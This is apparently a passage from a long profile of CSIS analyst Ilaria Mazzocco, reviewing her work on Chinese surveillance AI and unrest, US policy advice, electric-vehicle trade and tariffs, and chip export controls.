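Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, an average of $35 million compared with $20 million, so they might have grown faster in any case. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. The measure of output is crude because it counts registered software products, not their quality or profits, and the program that sorted the products by intended customer was right only 72% of the time. Random sorting errors would probably make the measured effect smaller rather than create a false one.

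*AI-tocracy* links this finding back to unrest. Firms that won their first police contract just after unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, around half of them commercial. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest. They released about ten more software products than those firms, too, but the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant when the authors controlled for firm and contract size. The authors consider this control too strict because a large contract is one way unrest could help a supplier.

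The whole loop is plausible, but some parts have better support than others. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of its AI innovation. The contract data end in 2019. Mazzocco thought purchases had probably grown since then because of China's "zero-Covid" controls, while Triolo thought the boom in new facial recognition companies was probably over.

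### Other kinds of AI and exports

Government demand for facial recognition might draw money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. Yang said at the launch that it was impossible to tell from the studies whether this happens, because they cover only one sector. Mazzocco suggested in the feature that China's focus on surveillance might leave less public money for language AI, where Chinese systems then ranked lower than in facial recognition.

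Her assessment was reasonable in 2022, when she relied on contests from the previous two years, but it is now out of date. By late 2026, Chinese developers were making the best open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and their models were only some months behind the strongest American ones. Spending on surveillance did not keep China out of language AI, though it may have slowed its progress.

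Triolo also warned against drawing conclusions about Chinese exports from a study of Chinese police. Beraja, Kao and colleagues later examined exports directly in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) and found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely buyers, especially after domestic unrest. This resembles the first step of the loop inside China, but it does not show that the technology reduces unrest in importing countries.

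### Mazzocco's advice to Washington

At the launch, Mazzocco said the hardest part of the feature had been "the so-what question". She had to consider whether the United States should try to advance faster or to slow China down, and how either would affect human rights. She was used to writing about commercial competition rather than surveillance. Most of her advice is about how the United States can advance faster.

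She began with rules for data and surveillance. She wanted the United States to develop its own data protection system, learning from the European Union's, and to agree with allies on standards for using and selling facial recognition. Otherwise, she argued, Beijing and Brussels would set the rules. She also warned against weakening privacy protections to compete with China.

Mazzocco recommended releasing some public data for work on health and climate change, and asked the government not to concentrate its AI spending on military and surveillance uses. Someone else could easily use the second study to argue the opposite, that American police should share more video with AI companies. Her recommendations depend on judgements about privacy and the public good, which were outside the scope of the studies.

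To strengthen American AI, she proposed making it easier for foreign science graduates to stay, though she admitted that broad immigration reform was unlikely. She also proposed improving schools, funding small companies through the difficult stage between research and a sellable product, and working more closely with Taiwan and South Korea on computer chips. Little of this advice depends on the two studies, and it would be just as reasonable if facial recognition had no effect on unrest.

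Her third set of proposals concerned existing restrictions. By mid-2022, the US government had put 19 Chinese facial recognition companies linked to surveillance in Xinjiang on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Since 2019 it had also barred federal agencies from buying cameras from Dahua and Hikvision, but some research indicated that American sellers were unwittingly supplying agencies with relabelled Chinese cameras. Mazzocco called for more enforcement funding and more thorough supplier audits by companies.

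She doubted that such measures would change the Chinese state's aims. Its police tracked dissidents effectively long before AI, which adds to their capacity but does not change their goals. She cited Russia, which was still fighting in Ukraine despite sanctions, as a warning about the limits of economic pressure. She suggested also looking for diplomatic tools, including more support for asylum seekers.

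It may be easier to change a company's behaviour than a government's. Triolo, who had dealt with the facial recognition company Megvii, said it reduced its work in Xinjiang and tried to set up an AI ethics board after the United States listed it. But it had no realistic way to get off the list, so it had less reason to go further. Triolo wanted clear standards that companies could meet to be removed. Yuchtman also preferred encouraging better conduct to punishment, and warned that Chinese firms might respond to a ban in ways nobody intended. Mazzocco's proposals would make the restrictions harder to evade, but they don't give companies a way to earn removal from the list.

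### Science, private firms and industrial policy

CSIS has published several more of Mazzocco's features for Big Data China. In December 2022, she and Qin (Maya) Mei wrote *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science*. They drew attention to this harm while many people in Washington worried that American universities and companies had hurt the United States by helping to build China's high-tech sector. The harm to American science is also a problem for Mazzocco's advice on AI, which relies on the United States continuing to attract foreign scientists.

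Two features deal with private companies. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?*, which she wrote with Kennedy in February 2023, starts from the old expectation that privatisation would change China's politics as well as its economy. She returned to the subject alone in March 2024 with *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*. Both features look beyond the legal category of "private", since a firm can have private owners and still have close ties to the state. The credit estimate in "Red Ink" is based on ownership, so it cannot capture such ties.

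Mazzocco and Featherston published *Wins and Losses* in November 2024, when foreign governments were increasingly accusing China of subsidising more factories than the world needed. They found the success of China's industrial policy uneven. "Red Ink" had estimated what the policy costs, and this feature examined what China gets for the money. At MacroPolo, Mazzocco had already described a similarly mixed record for EVs.

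## Testimony, policy advice and press commentary

### The 2023 testimony

On 21 August 2023, Mazzocco testified about Chinese EVs before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In her written statement, *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization*, she argued that these cars challenged the United States mainly because they were cheap. In 2022, a fifth of the electric models on sale in China cost less than $15,000, while no electric model in the United States or Europe cost less than $20,000. She acknowledged that differences in size and quality make exact comparisons difficult. She also wrote that production in China might save up to $10,000 per car, citing only a news report of one parts supplier's estimate.

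China supplied 35% of the world's electric car exports in 2022, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Many of the exported cars were foreign brands. In the first half of 2023, Tesla accounted for almost 40% of China's EV exports, and joint ventures between Chinese and European companies for another 9.5%. Chinese firms were also exporting more, partly because a price war at home led them to seek buyers abroad. Mazzocco thought weaker firms might be slow to close or merge because local governments' investment funds owned shares in some of them.

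Mazzocco doubted that China could repeat its EV success in every industry. Makers of hydrogen vehicles had received similar incentives for just as long without a comparable breakthrough. EV policy had worked partly by lowering prices for ordinary buyers, which she thought would be harder for AI, advanced computing or biotechnology. Chinese AI companies have done well since then, which is consistent with her claim, since she said only that the government could not apply the lessons of EVs directly.

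Mazzocco advised against slowing the American switch to EVs, arguing that the rest of the world was switching anyway and that complete protection from competition would leave American carmakers further behind. She supported the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and industry law. She also wanted the government to decide when Chinese companies could join American EV supply chains, and to look for trade measures that would diversify those chains without raising costs. She thought some Chinese investment might be welcome if it helped with this and met high labour and environmental standards. Finally, she recommended coordinating with allies so that their separate responses did not turn into a tariff war.

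The US tariff on Chinese cars was then 27.5%, which she thought would make exports to the United States hard but not impossible. BYD had just released the Seagull, a small hatchback, for about $11,000. The tariff would have raised that to about $14,000, before shipping and any changes to meet American safety rules. She told the commissioners that she was not suggesting a higher tariff, but that a lower one would probably not be ideal either. The rate on Chinese EVs has since risen to 100%, which would bring the Seagull to only about $22,000 before other duties, so the tariff is probably not the only thing keeping such cars out. Commerce Department rules also restrict internet-connected vehicles, and some of their software and hardware, if they have ties to China, Gizmodo reported.

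Christopher Gopal, a supply chain consultant who testified alongside Mazzocco, wanted tighter limits. In the hearing transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2023), he proposed binding rules on where companies may buy critical products, with consequences for executives who rely mainly on China. He considered a supply chain critical if a disruption would seriously hurt the country and recovery would be slow and expensive. Mazzocco preferred a narrow definition, because "otherwise everything becomes critical". She considered EVs and batteries very important to the economy but much less worrying for national security.

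Batteries look critical by Gopal's test even if no army uses them, because the United States would need years to replace Chinese suppliers. Mazzocco's own testimony supports him. She said that Chinese companies had a decade of experience making batteries cheaply and in large numbers, and that no American company was really doing so. But the same facts also support her point that the United States could hardly build a battery industry without some Chinese involvement.

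Her advice on Chinese investment was incomplete. When a commissioner asked under what conditions Chinese companies should receive American subsidies, she said she had no exact conditions to offer because they would depend on the industry and the company. She said she had seen nothing to suggest that the battery makers CATL, which was working with Ford, and Gotion, which planned a factory in Michigan, were a risk, but that she might not have access to all the documents. Her written statement also doesn't cover what a connected car might record or who could control its software, concerns that have since become a large part of the security case against Chinese cars.

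Another commissioner asked what she would do if she could wave a magic wand. She chose research into recycling, new battery chemistries and ways of using fewer minerals, with more help to turn the results into products. She also wanted closer cooperation with other countries and reform of the permit system. She said American universities already do strong research, but China has been much better at commercialising it.

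### Canada and the European Union

In January 2026, Canada and the European Union each created a way for more Chinese-made EVs to enter their markets. Mazzocco explained the two decisions in *Canada and the European Union* (2026), a CSIS commentary.

The EU had charged extra tariffs on battery EVs from China since 2024, after an investigation into subsidies. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Tesla to 35.3% for the Chinese carmaker SAIC. On 12 January 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how a company could instead offer a "price undertaking", a promise not to sell below an agreed minimum price. For example, if a car enters Europe at €30,000 and faces a 20% tariff, it costs €36,000, of which €6,000 goes to public budgets. Under a minimum price of €36,000, the buyer pays the same, but the carmaker keeps the €6,000. Mazzocco pointed out that the company could spend this money on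 more production or research, so the arrangement might help Chinese firms without making European ones more competitive. At that point, however, only Volkswagen had applied, for a Cupra model that it makes in China.

On 16 January, Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese EVs a year at a tariff of 6.1% instead of 100%. In return, China would cut its tariff on Canadian canola seed from about 85% to 15%, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute. Prime Minister Mark Carney stressed that 49,000 cars is a small share of a market of about 1.8 million. Mazzocco instead compared the quota with EV sales, which were just under 165,000 in the first eleven months of 2025. The quota is almost 30% of that, enough to matter if the cars are cheap. The Canadian government hoped that many would cost less than C$35,000 (about $25,000).

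Mazzocco concluded that Canada and the EU both wanted Chinese technology and investment, and were trying to limit the number or price of the cars rather than stop the trade. She also argued that US allies have a reason to stabilise their trade with Beijing because Washington uses its leverage to win concessions from them. This explanation fits Canada better than the EU. Canada followed the United States in closing its market in 2024, then reversed course as its relations with Washington changed. The EU had said when it introduced its tariffs that it would consider alternatives, so its guidance in January continued an existing policy.

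The Canadian deal has critics on both sides of the border. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, warned in *Canada's Bet on Beijing Puts USMCA at Risk* (2026) that it could damage relations with the United States and endanger the renegotiation of the North American trade agreement. Mazzocco also expected it to complicate those talks, but she saw this as a reason for Washington to pay more attention to what its allies want. Unifor, the union that represents most Canadian car workers, feared that Canada would become a "dumping ground" at their expense. The effect on these workers will depend on how many of the imports replace cars made in Canada and whether Chinese companies build anything there. The terms of the deal, which Mazzocco called "particularly opaque", did not settle either question.

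### Chinese carmakers in the United States

By September 2026 the American debate had moved from Chinese car imports to Chinese factories in the United States. President Trump said he would be "okay" with a Chinese company making cars in the country if it hired Americans, but he still ruled out imports. Chi reported this in *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture* (2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*. Six industry groups, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Tesla, asked the White House to keep Chinese carmakers out altogether. They argued that even a plant in the United States would give Chinese firms a foothold at the expense of existing manufacturers, according to Qi in *More US protectionism against Chinese carmakers to backfire* (2026).

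Mazzocco's 2023 advice on investment was closer to Trump's position than to the industry's, but she gave it mainly with batteries in mind. Her argument for letting in Chinese battery makers does not automatically apply to car plants, because a battery maker can supply Ford, while a BYD car plant would compete with it.

Opponents of admitting Chinese cars have a serious argument about jobs. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that letting them in would be "devastating" to American manufacturing (Bloomberg, *Ford CEO Farley Says Chinese Carmakers Should Be Kept Out of US*, 2026). The Alliance for American Manufacturing warned that the car industry's supply chain would collapse (Axios, *U.S. manufacturers urge Trump to keep Chinese vehicles out*, 2026). The argument does not depend on Chinese companies competing unfairly. Factories become more efficient with experience, and a price war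 could close American EV plants before they have gained enough. Suppliers would close too, their skilled workers would find other jobs, and the country would lose plants that it might need for military production in an emergency.

Mazzocco replied in 2023 that complete protection makes companies less competitive, and that tariffs raise the price of EVs, which pushes buyers back to petrol cars. Protection could still be worthwhile if American carmakers used the time to catch up. But she noted in January 2026 that they had cut back their EV plans and that the federal government had reduced its incentives to buy EVs. These changes make the carmakers less likely to be ready to compete when the protection ends.

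The security argument goes beyond finished cars. In a letter to Farley dated 3 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) accused Ford of tying its future to "Chinese state-backed enterprises" and relying on the technology of foreign adversaries. If a carmaker cannot quickly replace a Chinese part or program, Beijing can threaten to withhold it. China showed it was willing to use such power when it restricted rare earth metals in 2025, which makes Mazzocco's earlier view of the security risk look too relaxed. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Urges Ford to Cut Ties* (2026), the department's summary of the letter, adds that Ford's choices hurt skilled American workers.

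Ford wants protection from Chinese companies at home but works with them abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, criticized this in *Ford Actively Helping the Rise of China's Auto Industry* (2026), after Ford agreed to build cars for the Chinese company Geely in Spain. The government has not been consistent either. Eckert reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised Ford's plan to move some Lincoln production from China to the United States from 2030, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it too slow. Companies still lacked the clear framework that Mazzocco had asked for three years earlier.

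In October 2026, CSIS listed 179 press items for Mazzocco, and at least six of the latest eight were about Chinese cars or the technology in them. The *South China Morning Post* cited her on 14 July in an article on why transfers of Chinese technology to American carmakers are still out of the question. Reuters cited her on 21 July in "U.S. auto industry races to purge Chinese connected-car hardware amid federal push" and on 9 September in "Ford caught in escalating Washington clash over China deals". On 24 September, NBC News cited her in a report on carmakers that see Germany as a warning against letting Chinese companies build EVs in the United States. The outlets chose these topics and headlines, which do not indicate her opinions.

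### Export controls on chips and AI

In April 2026, Mazzocco, Koren, Kennedy and Luck argued in the CSIS commentary *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that the United States had damaged its export controls by using them to bargain.

For decades the United States kept these controls fairly narrow and agreed on most of them with other countries. In October 2022, the Biden administration acted alone to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which developers use to train and run AI, and to the machines that make them. It also claimed authority over foreign products whose makers used certain American technology. The government added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024.

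The two countries then retaliated against each other. After Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earths, and in May it stopped all rare earth exports. The United States responded with controls on chip design software and on ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear military use. In June, China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted the new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In September, the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its restricted list, and China answered with much broader rules on rare earths. Both sides soon suspended these measures for a year.

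The four authors argue that allies have less reason to join American controls if Washington may trade them away. The controls on design software lasted only weeks, but Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies and kept its sense of urgency after the controls ended. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56% said licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. These companies would gain from looser rules, so they have an interest in stressing the costs. More staff could also speed up reviews without any change in what the government restricts.

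A supporter of strict controls could accept much of this. If the mistake was to bargain away the controls, the government could refuse to negotiate over them and stop selling the H20. Officials justified the 2022 rules by arguing that China uses such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The commentary contains no estimate of how much the rules have slowed these uses or Chinese AI in general. According to the commentary, the rules pushed China to develop substitutes faster, but China was seeking independence from American technology long before 2022. Chinese AI still trails American AI slightly, but nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls.

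The evidence is better for some controls than for others. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* credits the restrictions on chipmaking machines, which the United States arranged with Japan and the Netherlands, with setting China back years. It also argues that the ban on selling chips only sped up Chinese efforts to make them. This supports Mazzocco and her co-authors' preference for working with allies. However, by their own account, Washington claimed authority over machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government adopted similar controls, so initial unilateral pressure may have helped to produce a joint policy.

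The authors would keep targeted controls for military purposes and have small groups of allies agree on them. Changing a control through the existing international arrangement takes about three years, and Russia, as a member, can block any proposal. They also want Washington and Beijing to discuss common limits, including standards for adding companies to control lists and removing them. The removal standards fill a gap in Mazzocco's 2022 advice, which called for better enforcement against surveillance companies but offered them no way off the Entity List. Common limits would still be hard to negotiate, because each government would have to give up some freedom to retaliate.

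Mazzocco appeared with Will Todman and Mark P. Dallas on the CSIS podcast episode "Are we thinking about tech competition with China the right way?" on 12 February 2026. She has interviewed Kennedy on his podcast, *China Field Notes*. For Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, she took part in a CSIS preview on 14 September and a discussion of the summit's consequences for economic security on 28 September.
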